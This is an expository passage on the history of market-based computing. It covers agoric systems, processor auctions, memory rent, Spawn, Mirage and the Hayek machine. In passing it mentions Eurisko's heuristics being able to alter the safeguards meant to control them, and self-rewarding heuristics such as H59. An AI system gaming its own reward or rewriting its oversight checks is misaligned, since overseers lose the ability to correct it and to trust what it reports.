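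Their comparison of the different systems can be summarized as follows:

| System | What multiplies | Measure of success | Basic rules | Typical stable strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's tournament | Strategies | Points | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Nice and retaliatory |
| Life | Genes | Population, biomass, free energy | Physics and the genetic system | Teeth and armor |
| AM and Eurisko | Heuristics | "Interestingness" | Privileged judging heuristics | Self-rewarding |
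| Human culture | Ideas and habits | Popularity | Human psychology | Practical usefulness or sheer appeal |
| Human markets | Firms and business ideas | Net worth | Property rights, enforced afterward by law | Productive and wary |
| Software markets | Software objects | Net worth | Property rights, enforced in advance by the software | Productive and wary |

"Teeth and armor" stands for all the ways living things take resources from others or defend their own. Trees, for example, use much of their energy to grow tall trunks because their neighbors would otherwise shade them. If all plants stayed short, they could store that energy instead.

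In a market that rules out theft, participants can obtain goods only if the owners agree to part with them. Owners who give goods away lose resources and influence, so nobody can rely on gifts for long. Participants therefore have to trade, which makes producers useful to their customers. Producers can also cheat, and Miller and Drexler expect cheats to prosper at first in a new market with many careless buyers. But careless buyers lose money, so careful buyers come to account for more of the spending, and cheats run out of customers. This is why the last column describes market participants as both productive and wary.

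The argument depends on buyers noticing that a seller has cheated them. In Axelrod's games, each player sees what the other did before the next move. But a program that buys a false proof that looks convincing may never discover the error. Miller and Drexler concede that checking can be expensive and that many buyers deal with a seller only once. They suggest that reputation services could help by spreading that cost over many buyers. They describe much of this analysis as hypotheses that researchers should test by building a system and letting outsiders add programs to it.

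### Rules that programs cannot break

In the table, human and software markets have the same stable strategy but different means of enforcement. Human law leaves theft physically possible and tries to catch and punish thieves, but some escape, and the police also need supervision. In software, a designer can leave out any operation that would let one object take another's money, so an object cannot steal however much it would gain.

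*Comparative Ecology* treats such rules as the software equivalent of physical laws, and *Markets and Computation* explains why they must lie at the foundation of the system. Security depends on what programs cannot do, and a new layer of software cannot remove abilities that programs beneath it already have. If a designer writes a secure programming language inside an insecure one, programs in the secure language are safe from each other, but a program in the insecure language can bypass those protections and interfere with all of them. Lenat had the same difficulty because Eurisko's heuristics could have altered any safeguard he wrote to control them.

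Lenat's protected layer was itself a rule enforced in advance. Miller and Drexler accepted the need for such a layer, but wanted it to protect ownership and payments and let objects that could evolve determine which ideas were valuable.

They list four problems that this kind of enforcement would not solve: fraud, economy-wide booms and slumps, monopolies, and goods that benefit objects whether or not they pay. A simple mechanism can check that the owner of some money agreed to transfer it. To check for fraud, it would have to determine what the seller promised and whether the buyer received it, even though each pair of programs may communicate in its own way. The only law against fraud they considered both essential and workable was a ban on using another object's trademark.

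Miller and Drexler were reluctant to leave the remaining problems to a government of objects. If every object had a vote, for example, programs would create huge numbers of useless objects just to vote. They thought the simplest approach to booms and monopolies was to build a market without special safeguards and see what happened.

The organizational theorist Thomas Malone was more optimistic about fraud, arguing that people could simply write software traders that did not exploit one another. *Markets and Computation* accepts this for a system that one person or team designs and that does not evolve. In an open system, the programs have many authors, who may want to take advantage of each other, and evolution may produce dishonest programs that nobody wrote, such as H59.

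### How an agoric system would work

Miller and Drexler use "open system" to mean software that runs across many computers, changes over time, and serves owners with different goals. The participants are objects, which range from small programs to large databases. An agoric system must protect three things that belong to an object but let the object share them by consent.

The first is information, meaning an object's internal data, which no other object can read or change. The second is access, meaning the ability to send messages to another object. An object can get access to another only by creating it, by receiving access from its own creator, or by receiving it in a message from an object that already has it. The third is computing resources, such as a block of memory or a slice of processor time. Many programming systems already protected the first two, but a round-robin scheduler does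 not protect the third, because a program can get extra turns by copying itself.

When one object asks another for a service, the request includes access to an expense account. The object that does the work draws its costs from that account and may add a charge. The requesting object can limit its spending by opening a new account with a fixed sum, but the money may run out before the work is finished. It can also use a "shadow account", which passes the charges on to the real account and keeps a running total. Inside a single computer with one owner, the money simply circulates.

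The case for this bookkeeping comes largely from Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner can gather everything people know about their own circumstances, and that prices let people coordinate without pooling that knowledge. A high price for steel leads a manufacturer to use less of it, even if the manufacturer doesn't know why steel is scarce. In an agoric system, an object only needs to check that it can sell its output for more than its inputs cost. If prices reflect what others would have done with those inputs, this check also serves the rest of the system.

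*Markets and Computation* illustrates the point with two tasks and two computers. The high-priority task proves theorems, and the lower-priority task simulates fluid flow. Both would run better on the faster computer, but the simulation would benefit much more because that machine has special hardware for numerical work. A scheduler that goes by priority gives the faster computer to the theorem prover.

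Suppose the theorem prover values the faster computer at 10 and the slower one at 9, while the simulation values them at 8 and 1. The priority rule gives the theorem prover the faster computer, for a total value of 11. Swapping the computers would raise the total to 17. The simulation would gain 7 and the theorem prover would lose only 1, so the simulation could pay the theorem prover 3 to swap and both would be better off. Neither needs information about the other's work. The result depends on the simulation's 8 being a true measure of its usefulness, which the exchange does not check.

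Prices can also guide smaller decisions. A program that has calculated a result can store it or recalculate it each time. If recalculation costs 2 units and other objects request the result three times an hour, storing it is worthwhile as long as storage costs less than 6 units an hour. When memory becomes scarce, the rent rises and objects discard the stored results that save them the least.

Most programmers would not want to write this sort of reasoning into every object. Miller and Drexler therefore proposed business agents, specialized objects that make such choices for other objects. For example, a program that needs a table of data could ask an agent to select a suitable kind. The agent might first supply a trial version that records how the program uses the table, and later replace it with a faster or cheaper one. Other agents would set prices, negotiate contracts or choose suppliers.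 An object could start with a fixed agent that chose its other agents, and objects with bad agents would tend to lose to competitors.

Agents would also need to know whom to trust. Blacklists would not work if a dishonest object could easily adopt a new name, so *Markets and Computation* recommends relying on good reputations. A new object could earn trust by depositing money that it would lose if it performed badly. Reputation services could buy from sellers anonymously, as restaurant critics do, and sell their findings. A seller that could not tell a reputation service from an ordinary customer would have a reason to treat both well.

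### Auctioning the processor

An auction for processor time has an unusual difficulty. A program must be running to raise its bid, but it can't run until it wins. If its bid is too low, it may wait forever without finding out. Drexler and Miller solve this by letting bids rise automatically. They picture an auction house full of escalators that move at different speeds. A program chooses an escalator and a starting bid, and after that:

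current bid = starting bid + rate of increase × time waited

At the start of each time slice, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. One escalator keeps bids constant, for programs that want to offer a fixed amount. If the winning program cannot cover its bid, the auction house removes the program without running it and enters a fixed bid equal to the program's remaining money.

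Suppose A and B are on an escalator that adds 3 to their bids during each slice, C is on one that adds 1, and D has made a fixed bid of 8 for a single slice. After A, B or C runs, its bid starts again from zero.

| Slice | A's bid | B's bid | C's bid | D's bid | Winner | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9 | 10 | 8 | A | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 12 | 11 | 8 | B | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 12 | 8 | C | 8 |
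| 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 8 | D | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 6 | 1 | – | A | 6 |

C gets its turn even though its bid rises slowly. D's task is worth no more than 8, so D runs only when the other bids have fallen below 8. The argument that second-price auctions reward honest bids fits D best. A's bid rises because A has been waiting, whether or not its task has become more valuable.

With many bidders, the price of a slice settles at roughly the sum of the rates at which the bids rise. All the bids together rise by that sum during each slice, and in a steady state the winner's payment removes about the same amount. If 20 programs use the fast escalator and 40 use the slow one, the price is about 20 × 3 + 40 × 1, or 100. A fast bid takes about 33 slices to reach 100, so each fast program gets about 3% of the processor, while each slow program gets about 1%.

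Suppose one of the fast programs launches ten copies of itself, all on the fast escalator. The price rises to 130. Each copy gets about 2.3% of the processor, so the original and its copies together get about 25%, while the share of every other fast program falls from 3% to 2.3%. The program can still take more time, but it has to pay for it. The original spent an average of 3 units per slice, and with the copies their combined average spending is 33. The program will go bankrupt unless the extra processor time brings in enough money, though it can keep going if it has a large balance or can earn money without being useful.

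Drexler and Miller suggest that by default a program should start its bid at zero on the fastest escalator. If all programs do this, they take equal turns, as under a round-robin scheduler, except that each one pays. More sophisticated programs could save money by using slower escalators. When the price fluctuates, slow bids usually win during dips and fast ones often win at the peaks.

The auction house may need to limit starting bids so that a stream of newcomers with very high bids can't keep an existing bidder waiting indefinitely. With the limit, any program on the fastest escalator eventually runs, provided it can pay. Drexler and Miller leave open how high the limit should be and how many escalators to provide.

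### Rent and garbage collection

The same authors proposed managing memory through rent. A landlord ranks requests for space by the rent each object offers and accepts them from the top until the next one does not fit. Each accepted object then pays the highest rejected offer. For example, if there is room for three equal blocks and four objects offer 9, 7, 6 and 4, the first three get space and each pays 4. Landlords collect rent in advance so that no object can use memory and then fail to pay.

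This arrangement can also serve as a garbage collector, the part of a programming system that frees memory that programs no longer need. An ordinary garbage collector looks for data that running programs cannot reach. Under a rent system, an object that nobody uses has no income, so it eventually runs out of money and loses its space.

*Incentive Engineering* describes a case that is particularly difficult for ordinary methods, in which abandoned objects on different companies' computers refer to one another in a circle. From any one computer, the local object seems to be in use. One way to discover that the whole circle is useless is to move all the objects onto one machine, but the companies may not trust each other with their contents. If objects must pay rent, nobody has to move them, because the circle has no outside income and goes bankrupt, like the two heuristics that paid each other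 for favorable ratings.

Some objects are valuable even though nobody has used them yet. *Incentive Engineering* gives the example of an object containing plans for dealing with an asteroid impact. Such objects would have to survive on retainer fees from clients that might one day need them, but each client would have an incentive to let the others pay. Even an equal split of the rent would not stay fair, because clients could combine to pay less. If an object's rent is 30, three clients would pay 10 each. But two of them could deal with the object through a middleman and appear to be one client. The object would then charge the middleman and the third client 15 each, so the two sharing the middleman would pay only 7.50 each.

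The proposed solution treats retainer fees as investments. The object adds a surcharge each time a client uses it and distributes the proceeds to the clients that paid to keep it in memory. Suppose one client pays the full retainer of 30, and the object sets the surcharge at 3 based on an estimate of ten uses. If that client uses the object twice and another client uses it eight times, the first pays 6 in surcharges and gets its 30 back. The second pays 24, so it gains nothing by leaving the retainer to the first client.

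The calculation works only if the forecast of ten uses is about right, and clients may have reasons to give false forecasts. If they split the retainer equally, a frequent user would exaggerate its expected use to lower the surcharge, while an occasional user would understate it to get larger dividends. Drexler and Miller designed their "dividend algorithm" so that clients with accurate forecasts gain at the expense of those with inaccurate ones. They admit that a client could still profit from a false forecast if it knew enough about the errors in other clients' forecasts.

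The object that collects the surcharges may also cheat. It has an incentive to keep the money, underreport its earnings, or attract clients by understating what it will cost them later. *Incentive Engineering* suggests starting with standard components that recognize and trust one another. This would work until newer objects replaced them, which the paper expects to happen to most of these early arrangements.

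An object about to lose its space can send emergency requests to its clients, which can pass them on to their own clients until one of them pays. If the chain is long, the landlord may evict a useful object before the money arrives. The paper does not fully solve this problem and notes that nobody had run its code for the procedure.

Drexler and Miller also predicted some behavior that designers would not have to program. Copies of the same program might pool their savings, because evolution would favor copies that helped one another, as it does among genetically identical animals in a colony. They saw this as a cheap form of insurance. But pooling could help a large family of copies outbid a more useful rival that had only its own money.

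### Firms, overhead and simple traders

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets are so efficient. Companies, for example, don't usually hold an auction to decide which employee will answer the phone. Coase answered that using a market has costs. Buyers and sellers have to find each other, agree on terms, keep accounts and guard against dishonesty. Inside a firm, people can avoid much of this work by following instructions.

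*Markets and Computation* applies the same reasoning to software. Very small objects should not trade or even keep accounts. Somewhat larger ones might track costs to help with planning, but not negotiate. Only large objects with valuable transactions would benefit from a full market. Small objects could therefore form "firms" with simple rules for dividing their income, and competition would show how large they should be. The paper does not explain how a firm would keep free riders out, and Holland's work had shown how much depends on how a group divides its income.

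Drexler and Miller also looked for ways to reduce the overhead, such as charging at random. About once every 1,000 time slices, a system could check which small program is running and bill it for 1,000 slices. A program that uses 2% of the processor would receive about 2% of the bills, so over time it would pay roughly the right amount, even though the system would not track most of its activity. Drexler and Miller thought their processor auction would have about as much overhead per decision as existing schedulers. Their method of managing memory had much more overhead, and they recommended it only for large objects.

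Another open question was whether simple programs could trade competently. *Markets and Computation* cites laboratory experiments by the economist Vernon Smith in which people traded abstract tokens, communicating only through bids and acceptances. They knew nothing about each other's preferences, but prices quickly reached levels that are optimal in economic theory. Spencer Star had obtained similar efficiency with software traders that followed simple rules. These results suggest that finding a price does not require much intelligence. They are weaker evidence that simple programs can recognize fraud, because the traders always knew what they were buying.

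Miller and Drexler also offered reasons why nobody had yet built an agoric system. Better programming tools had let people build larger programs without markets, and the overhead was not worthwhile in small systems, though they thought some systems were probably already large and varied enough to benefit. Academic programmers also had less need for royalties because they already earned a reputation for useful work. The closest evidence for the design in 1988 therefore came from human markets, laboratory experiments and small simulations. By 1992, Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues had described in *Spawn* a working market for idle time on a network of computers.

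## Markets for computer time in practice, 1968 to the 2010s

People were auctioning computer time twenty years before the agoric papers. Ivan Sutherland's *A Futures Market in Computer Time* (1968) describes how users of Harvard's PDP-1, which could serve only one person at a time, bid for future blocks of time. Each user had a fixed allowance of "yen", larger for more important projects, and wrote bids on a posted schedule, where a higher bid displaced a lower one. Users got their yen back after their time on the machine, so nobody could run out for a month or save up enough to monopolize it.

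### Spawn and the market for idle workstations

Spawn, which Waldspurger and colleagues built at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, automated the bidding. Office workstations sat idle for much of the day, and Spawn let their owners sell the unused time. An auction program on each idle machine took sealed bids for the next slice of time, typically a minute long. Just before the current slice ended, the program sold the next one to the highest bidder at the price of the second-highest bid. A lone bidder paid nothing. An application could declare its tasks "friendly" to each other so that their bids did not raise each other's prices.

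A user's main program received a steady income and divided it among the managers below it in a tree of tasks. Each manager ran part of the job and funded subtasks of its own. If the main program received 12 units a minute and income was split equally between two children at each level, each child would get 6 and each grandchild 3. The newest tasks used their share to bid for more machines, so a job spread across the network when machine time was cheap and shrank when it was expensive. Managers could hold money back or favor their most cost-effective children, but they could not create or destroy money.

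A subtask in Spawn received an allowance from its parent and did not sell its results. The market allocated compute but did not assign credit, so managers had to judge which subtasks deserved money. Human administrators negotiated the users' incomes, although some users could also earn money by selling time on their own machines.

Waldspurger and colleagues tested Spawn on Monte Carlo simulations, which average the results of many random trials and are easy to split up. Processor time roughly followed funding. In a simulated network of 64 machines, three programs with incomes in the ratio 3:2:1 got time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1. The match was looser on 36 machines, where programs with incomes in the ratio 10:5:1 got time in the ratio 12.11:4.68:1. In another test, a program that joined later with 70% of the total income got about 60% of the machines' time.

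On average, prices also tracked funding. In a market of six machines that received 0.06 units of funding a second, each machine should have sold for 0.01 units a second, and the measured average was 0.0098. When a new program doubled the total funding in a similar market, the price doubled within a few rounds.

Individual auctions were much less steady. With three bidders earning 1, 2 and 3 units per round, the price of a single machine averaged 6 but fluctuated between 3 and 8. The Spawn team concluded that a system could skip the auction and divide each machine in proportion to the bidders' incomes, which would give the same average price without the fluctuations. The team assumed in its tests that programs were honest, because Spawn had no defense against users who forged its currency.

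### Old information and chaos

Two of Spawn's designers, Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg, had already studied a more general source of instability. In *The Behavior of Computational Ecologies* (1988), they modeled many agents that choose between resources using delayed and imperfect information. For two machines, the model is:

d*f*/d*t* = *α*(*ρ* − *f*)

Here *f* is the share of agents using machine 1, *α* is the rate at which agents reconsider their choice, and *ρ* is the probability that an agent reconsidering now will prefer machine 1. If *ρ* is higher than *f*, more agents join machine 1 than leave it. The probability depends on the payoffs of the two machines, *G*₁ and *G*₂:

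*ρ* = ½[1 + erf((*G*₁ − *G*₂)/2*σ*)]

The function erf comes from the bell curve, and *σ* is the typical error in an agent's estimate of each payoff. Nearly every agent picks the better machine when *σ* is small, but the choice is almost random when *σ* is large. The payoffs depend on how many agents use each machine, but agents see the shares as they were a time *τ* ago, so they may rush to a machine that was empty then and is now full.

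For example, suppose machine 1 gives a payoff of 4 + 7*f* − (16/3)*f*² and machine 2 gives 4 + 3*f*, where *f* is the share of agents using machine 1. Machine 1's payoff rises as the first agents arrive, perhaps because they share results, then falls as it gets crowded. The two payoffs are equal, at 6.25, when 75% of the agents use machine 1. If the delay is much longer than the time agents take to reconsider, the agents move in rounds, responding each time to the shares in the previous round.

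If *σ* is 1, the share on machine 1 settles at about 62%. If *σ* is 0.5, it ends up swinging between 28% and 84% indefinitely. If *σ* is 0.35, the swings become irregular, and two runs that start almost identically soon have nothing in common:

| Round | Share on machine 1, first run | Share on machine 1, second run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 51% |
| 1 | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 6% | 6% |
| 3 | 66% | 68% |
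| 4 | 73% | 70% |
| 5 | 57% | 66% |
| 6 | 87% | 74% |
| 7 | 13% | 53% |

This sensitivity to tiny differences is characteristic of chaos. With up-to-date information, the same agents would have moved smoothly to a share of about 68% and stayed there. The swings also reduce earnings. In round 2 the average agent earns about 4.2, a third less than at the 75% split. The agents with the most accurate estimates contribute most to the swings, because they all react strongly to the same outdated information.

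Hogg and Huberman proposed a remedy in *Controlling Chaos in Distributed Systems* (1991). They used several types of agent that evaluated resources differently, and increased the numbers of whichever types performed well. When most agents crowd onto one machine, those using other machines earn more and multiply. The population becomes more diverse and its agents stop moving together. In the simulations, the chaos died away. Selection by earnings helped the whole system here, but the model assumes that agents earn exactly what the machines deliver, so an agent cannot collect a payoff except by using a machine well.

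Waldspurger and colleagues took the warning seriously, because programs decide much faster than people and may differ less from one another. Spawn's prices did settle in tests, but only a few programs competed at a time.

### Mirage and the users who outbid it

In the 2000s, several groups tried using auctions to allocate equipment that researchers shared. Tycoon, which Kevin Lai and colleagues at Hewlett-Packard described in 2004, used a rule much like the one Spawn's designers eventually recommended. Each machine divided its processor in proportion to the bids, so users bidding 3, 2 and 1 got a half, a third and a sixth of it.

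Mirage produced the best record of how people behave in such a market. It allocated time on 148 wireless sensors in the ceiling of an Intel laboratory in Berkeley, and users had no other way to get it. *Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* (Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005) covers its first four months, from December 2004, when 11 research projects used over 312,000 sensor-hours. Users bid for combinations, such as any 32 sensors for 8 hours within the next two days. Every hour the system ranked the bids by value per sensor-hour, accepted them in that order wherever they fit, and charged winners what they had bid.

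*Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments* (AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2008) explains how the operators kept the virtual currency meaningful. The bank returned the winners' payments to all accounts in fixed proportions, so projects that stayed out of busy periods gained money to spend later. To stop idle projects from hoarding, the bank also took, every four hours, 5% of any savings above an account's starting balance.

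The value users placed on sensor time varied enough for an auction to be useful. Bids per sensor-hour varied by a factor of more than 10,000, and prices rose exponentially before conference deadlines. But the deadlines also gave users a reason to manipulate the auction, and the operators recorded four ways they did so.

Users could at first see each other's bids. When nobody else was bidding, some offered only 1 or 2 units, which did no harm unless a rival appeared. If one did, users were supposed to raise their bids until the sensors went to whoever valued them most. In practice, people bid once and perhaps revised the bid once, so the auction could close with bids below what the time was worth to them.

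The third trick, asking for fewer hours, was more damaging. Mirage sold time up to 72 hours ahead, and before a deadline all 72 hours would be taken. After that, one new hour came up for sale every hour. A user who wanted 32 hours had to wait for 32 new hours to accumulate, so a user who asked for 16 could take the first 16 as soon as they were available, however little they bid. Others responded by asking for still less, until winning bids were for only two hours and longer experiments could not get time.

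On March 29, 2005, the operators hid the bids and extended the window to 104 hours, with the rule that every booking had to start within the first 72. Bids for 16 and 32 hours now became eligible at the same moment, so asking for less time no longer let a user jump the queue. Four days later the operators recorded a new trick, which they called the auction sandwich. User B wanted all 97 sensors of one type for 32 hours. User A wanted the same sensors for 4 hours and split the request into three bids:

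| User | Sensors | Hours | Bid | Bid per sensor-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 97 | 32 | 1,590 | 0.51 |
| A | 40 | 4 | 130 | 0.81 |
| A | 24 | 4 | 5 | 0.05 |
| A | 33 | 4 | 1 | 0.01 |

A's bid for 40 sensors ranked first. Before the deadline everyone wanted all 97 sensors, so neither B's bid nor anyone else's still fit, and A won the remaining 57 with two tiny bids. A paid a total of 136 units for 388 sensor-hours, an average of 0.35 per sensor-hour, and beat a rival who had offered 0.51, although a single honest bid of 136 would have lost.

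Ng and colleagues considered several repairs, including a limit of one outstanding bid per user, a fee for each bid, and a slower algorithm that searches for the best combination of bids. None of these would make honest bidding the best strategy in general. A generalized version of Vickrey's second-price auction does this for combinations of goods, but computing its allocations and payments becomes impractical as the number of bids grows. Its guarantee also covers only one auction at a time, so a bidder who expects weaker competition in an hour can gain by waiting. Ng and colleagues described finding a mechanism that encourages honest bidding across repeated auctions of combinations as an open problem.

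Mirage's users were scientists trying to finish papers, and presumably few set out to break the auction, but they still found a gap in the new rules within days. All four tricks obeyed the currency rules and left every user's money intact. The tricks exploited gaps in how the auction turned bids into sensor time.

### Bellagio and the free alternative

Some of the same people ran Bellagio on the PlanetLab research network, where it attracted much less interest. PlanetLab gave every active user of a machine an equal share of it, so before deadlines many users had too little to be useful. Bellagio sold processor time on top of that free share, up to about three times the usual amount. It opened in February 2005, received 23 bids and closed that summer.

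AuYoung and colleagues blame the design of the trial rather than the idea of a market. Users already had a free share, they had to wait up to four hours for an auction, and many of their experiments were short of memory or disk speed, which Bellagio did not sell. These explanations are fair, but a programmer deciding whether to build a market into software usually has a free scheduler available too, so Bellagio may be a better guide to ordinary computing than Mirage.

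### Why most software still runs on schedulers

Overhead, the most obvious explanation for the absence of markets, does not fully explain it for large jobs. Spawn lost about 10% of its computing power with one-minute slices and under 8% with two-minute slices, and its designers traced most of the loss to diagnostic logging and a single overloaded file server. Overhead matters more for small transactions. Bredin, Kotz and Rus (1999), in *Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems*, point out that metering every instruction a program executes would probably be impractical, while a flat fee would rarely match what the program used.

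People's time is a larger cost. If a programmer spends a week writing code that finds cheaper computing, and that week costs $3,000, a saving of $10 a month will take 25 years to recover the money. Any program that handles money also needs protection that ordinary software lacks, which adds to the work.

Bidding is also difficult. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues (2005), in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, note that buyers have to state in advance how much of each resource they need, though a program's needs can change drastically with its input. The job fails if they ask for too little, and they are more likely to lose the auction if they ask for too much. They also have to put a price on, say, four hours of processor time in the week before a deadline. Virtual money makes this harder, because heavy users run out of it, other users hoard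 it, and each newcomer's starting balance adds to inflation. Shneidman and colleagues suggest using real money, but admit that researchers would resent losing a machine to a richer laboratory.

A simpler system often provides most of the benefit of a market. In the 1980s Thomas Malone and colleagues built Enterprise, in which idle machines competed for a task by estimating when they could finish it. Enterprise used no prices, but simulations still showed large gains over running each task on its owner's machine. The gains came from pooling idle computers, and a market is only one way to do that. Shneidman and colleagues give a similar reason why the pricing schemes of the late 1960s disappeared. Users of time-sharing machines mostly cooperated and one organization was usually in charge, so pricing was not worth its complexity.

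The explanation that best fits the record is that programs with the same owner have little to bargain over. Bredin and colleagues observed that in nearly every practical system of mobile agents (programs that move between computers), all the agents worked for one user or organization and had every reason to cooperate. The owner can write them to do so.

Prices can make such a system worse. Suppose one program holds a table that many others need. Each lookup costs it 1 unit, and a program that can't use the table must spend 5 to work out the answer itself. The efficient arrangement has only one copy of the table, which makes its holder a monopolist. If it maximizes profit, it may charge almost 5. Programs that value an answer at 3 then go without, although serving them would cost only 1, and others waste memory on private copies of past answers. A programmer who noticed this would merge the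 table with the programs that use it. But the merged program would still be a monopolist toward its own customers, so the same reasoning, which is Coase's argument about firms, would favor merging it with them too, and so on until one large firm remained and there was no market.

Programmers of conventional software rarely needed markets because their programs shared an owner. But shared ownership doesn't guarantee that programs will cooperate once they can evolve, as Eurisko's H59 showed.

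### Where priced compute took hold

Computing did acquire prices wherever users had separate budgets. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (2009, posted online in 2025), written at Google, proposes regular auctions, perhaps weekly. Users state which bundles of resources they want and the most they will pay. The operator sets a starting price for each pool of machines according to how busy it is, and a "clock" then raises the prices of whatever is in short supply until demand no longer exceeds supply. A weekly auction of large bundles avoids much of the overhead of selling every slice of time. Each bidder has its own needs, even if they all work for the same company.

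Cloud computing took the same idea to customers outside the company. Providers sell most of it at posted prices rather than by auction, in units as small as a gigabyte of memory for one second. In 2009 Amazon began renting out its spare machines at a fluctuating "spot" price. Customers named the most they would pay and lost the machine if the price rose above that. In 2017 Amazon made prices change more gradually and stopped requiring bids. Customers could still save money by accepting interruptions, but they no longer had to predict the price. Inside the rented machines, an ordinary scheduler usually still decides which program runs next.

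## The Hayek machine and the rules that make profit track contribution, 1987 to 2001

In the markets for computer time, people decided which work deserved money. In a market that learns from rewards, the market's own payments have to determine this. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber observe in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (2001) that the payments in Holland's classifier systems could create money out of nothing.

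One way this could happen was that the system replaced bankrupt rules with new ones and gave each a starting balance that no other rule had paid for. If every new rule starts with 100 units and loses them all in bad trades, 20 replacements give the other rules 2,000 units, as much as 40 rewards of 50 units each. A rule could then stay solvent by profiting from new rules' bad trades, without helping to earn any reward.

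Jürgen Schmidhuber required money to be conserved in his 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich. In his designs, called PSALMs, agents bid for the right to act, and the total amount of credit changes only when the outside world pays a reward or agents use up credit. Schmidhuber wanted the system to learn how to assign credit, so agents could also create, connect and modify other agents or transfer credit between them. The thesis drew partly on Eurisko. It reported only a few small tests, because the computers available to him were too weak for the self-improvement he had in mind.

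His "neural bucket brigade" of 1989 applied the same rule to a neural network, a web of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths served as money. An outside reward went to the connections leading into the active output units. Each connection between two active units also paid some of its strength to the connections that had activated the first unit, so reward moved backward through the network.

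Conserving money did not prevent theft, because theft leaves the total unchanged. According to Kwee and colleagues, agents in PSALM3, the last of the 1987 designs, could take money from others and spend it on actions that did not help the system.

### One owner at a time

Eric Baum, at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, tried to rule out both problems. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) introduced the Hayek machine, a population of small programs that buy and sell the right to act. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version, Hayek3, in detail.

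One agent at a time owns the "world", the whole task in its current state. Only the owner can act on the task, collect any reward it pays, and sell it. Before each auction, every agent simulates its own program on the current state and calculates a number that is in effect its estimate of the resulting state's value. It bids the smaller of that number and its entire wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous owner and carries out its actions, and then the next auction begins. The first winner has no previous owner to pay, so its bid leaves the economy.

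The owner can bid too. If it outbids everyone else it pays itself, so it can refuse to sell at no cost.

Baum and Durdanovic give the bids for one puzzle from the game Rush Hour, in which players slide cars back and forth on a crowded grid until a marked car can drive out. Four agents solved it, for a reward of 13:

| Agent | Paid | Received | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1052 | 6.75 | 7.37 | 0.62 |
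| A1011 | 7.37 | 9.21 | 1.84 |
| A1006 | 9.21 | 13.74 | 4.53 |
| A1198 | 13.74 | 13.00 | −0.74 |

The bids rise as the puzzle gets closer to a solution. A1198 bid slightly too much and lost money here, although it made a profit on other puzzles. (It also won a fifth auction, in which it paid itself.)

In the basic version of Hayek3, each agent whose wealth exceeds ten times the standard starting capital creates a slightly altered copy of itself in every auction. The parent provides the child's starting capital from its own wealth, and the child later pays the parent a tenth of any profit plus a small constant sum. Baum and Durdanovic set the starting capital at the largest possible reward in a run, so that a new agent could afford any sensible bid. In a run with rewards of up to 200, each child started with 200.

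Every agent also pays a tax of one millionth of a unit for each instruction it executes, which puts slow programs at a disadvantage. The system removes an agent when its wealth falls below its starting capital, and its parent gets back whatever is left. For example, a child that starts with 200 and loses 3 on its first deal is removed, and its parent recovers 197.

At the start there is no money, and creating agents is free. A hand-written agent called Seed, which never bids, produces programs made of random instructions. Once one of Seed's descendants gets a reward by chance, agents have to earn money before they can create others.

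### Why profit should follow contribution

Baum's argument, which builds on Miller and Drexler, requires that everything have an owner, that agents trade only by consent, and that trades conserve money. Baum and Durdanovic argue that if agents also accept only profitable deals, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing what the world pays the whole system.

The bookkeeping behind this is simple. Suppose a task takes *T* auctions. In auction *t* the winner bids *b*ₜ and then collects a reward *r*ₜ, which may be zero. Leaving out tax, its profit is:

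profitₜ = *r*ₜ + *b*ₜ₊₁ − *b*ₜ

After the last auction there is no next buyer, so the final *b*ₜ₊₁ is zero. When we add up the profits, every bid except the first appears once as a payment and once as income, and these cancel:

total profit = total reward − *b*₁

In the Rush Hour example, the four profits add up to 6.25, which is the reward of 13 minus the opening bid of 6.75. Trading only moves money between agents, so if a newcomer makes a profit while no other agent is worse off and the opening bid stays the same, the reward from the world must be larger.

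But a newcomer can make another agent worse off without trading with it, by taking its place. Suppose agent M buys a half-finished task for 5 and leaves it in a state that sells for 8. A newcomer, N, does the job less well and leaves a state that sells for only 7, but it bids 6. N wins and makes a profit of 1. The previous owner gets 1 more, M loses its profit of 3, and the system is 1 worse off. N could not have profited if M had bid 7.50, because N would have had to pay more than its result was worth.

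The argument therefore holds only if agents bid close to full value. Evolution favors such bids, since a copy of M that bids 7.50 would displace both M and N. Baum accordingly states the result in terms of competition in the abstract of his 1996 paper, saying that a newcomer can enter only if it has greater expected utility than its direct competitors.

One example shows why each of the three conditions matters. Suppose a competent agent can finish a task for a reward of 10 and bids 9 for it. A harmful agent would scramble the task so badly that nobody could earn more than 2 from it. Under Baum's rules, the harmful agent must pay more than 9 for the task and can resell it for at most 2, so it loses more than 7 each time.

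Without the rule of consent, an auction could draw the winner at random, with odds proportional to the bids, as Wilson's ZCS does. If the harmful agent bids 1 and another agent bids 9, the harmful agent wins one auction in ten, and the owner has to accept the lower bid. The harmful agent scrambles the task, resells it for 2 and makes a profit of 1. It survives because it never loses money, while the world's average payment falls from 10 to 9.2.

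If the system doesn't conserve money, a harmful agent can profit in a different way. Suppose every new agent starts with 20 units from outside the economy, and some newcomers, being random programs, will bid 12 for a scrambled task. The harmful agent can buy the task for 9.50, scramble it and sell it for 12. The newcomer goes broke, but another soon arrives with 20 units, so the harmful agent can keep earning 2.50 each time while the world pays nothing. In Hayek3, a newcomer's capital comes from its parent, so parents whose children make such bids lose wealth.

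Without clear ownership, the harmful agent can profit without buying anything. If it acts alongside the competent agent, cuts the reward from 10 to 6 and collects half, it makes 3. Holland's systems had this problem when active rules shared a reward.

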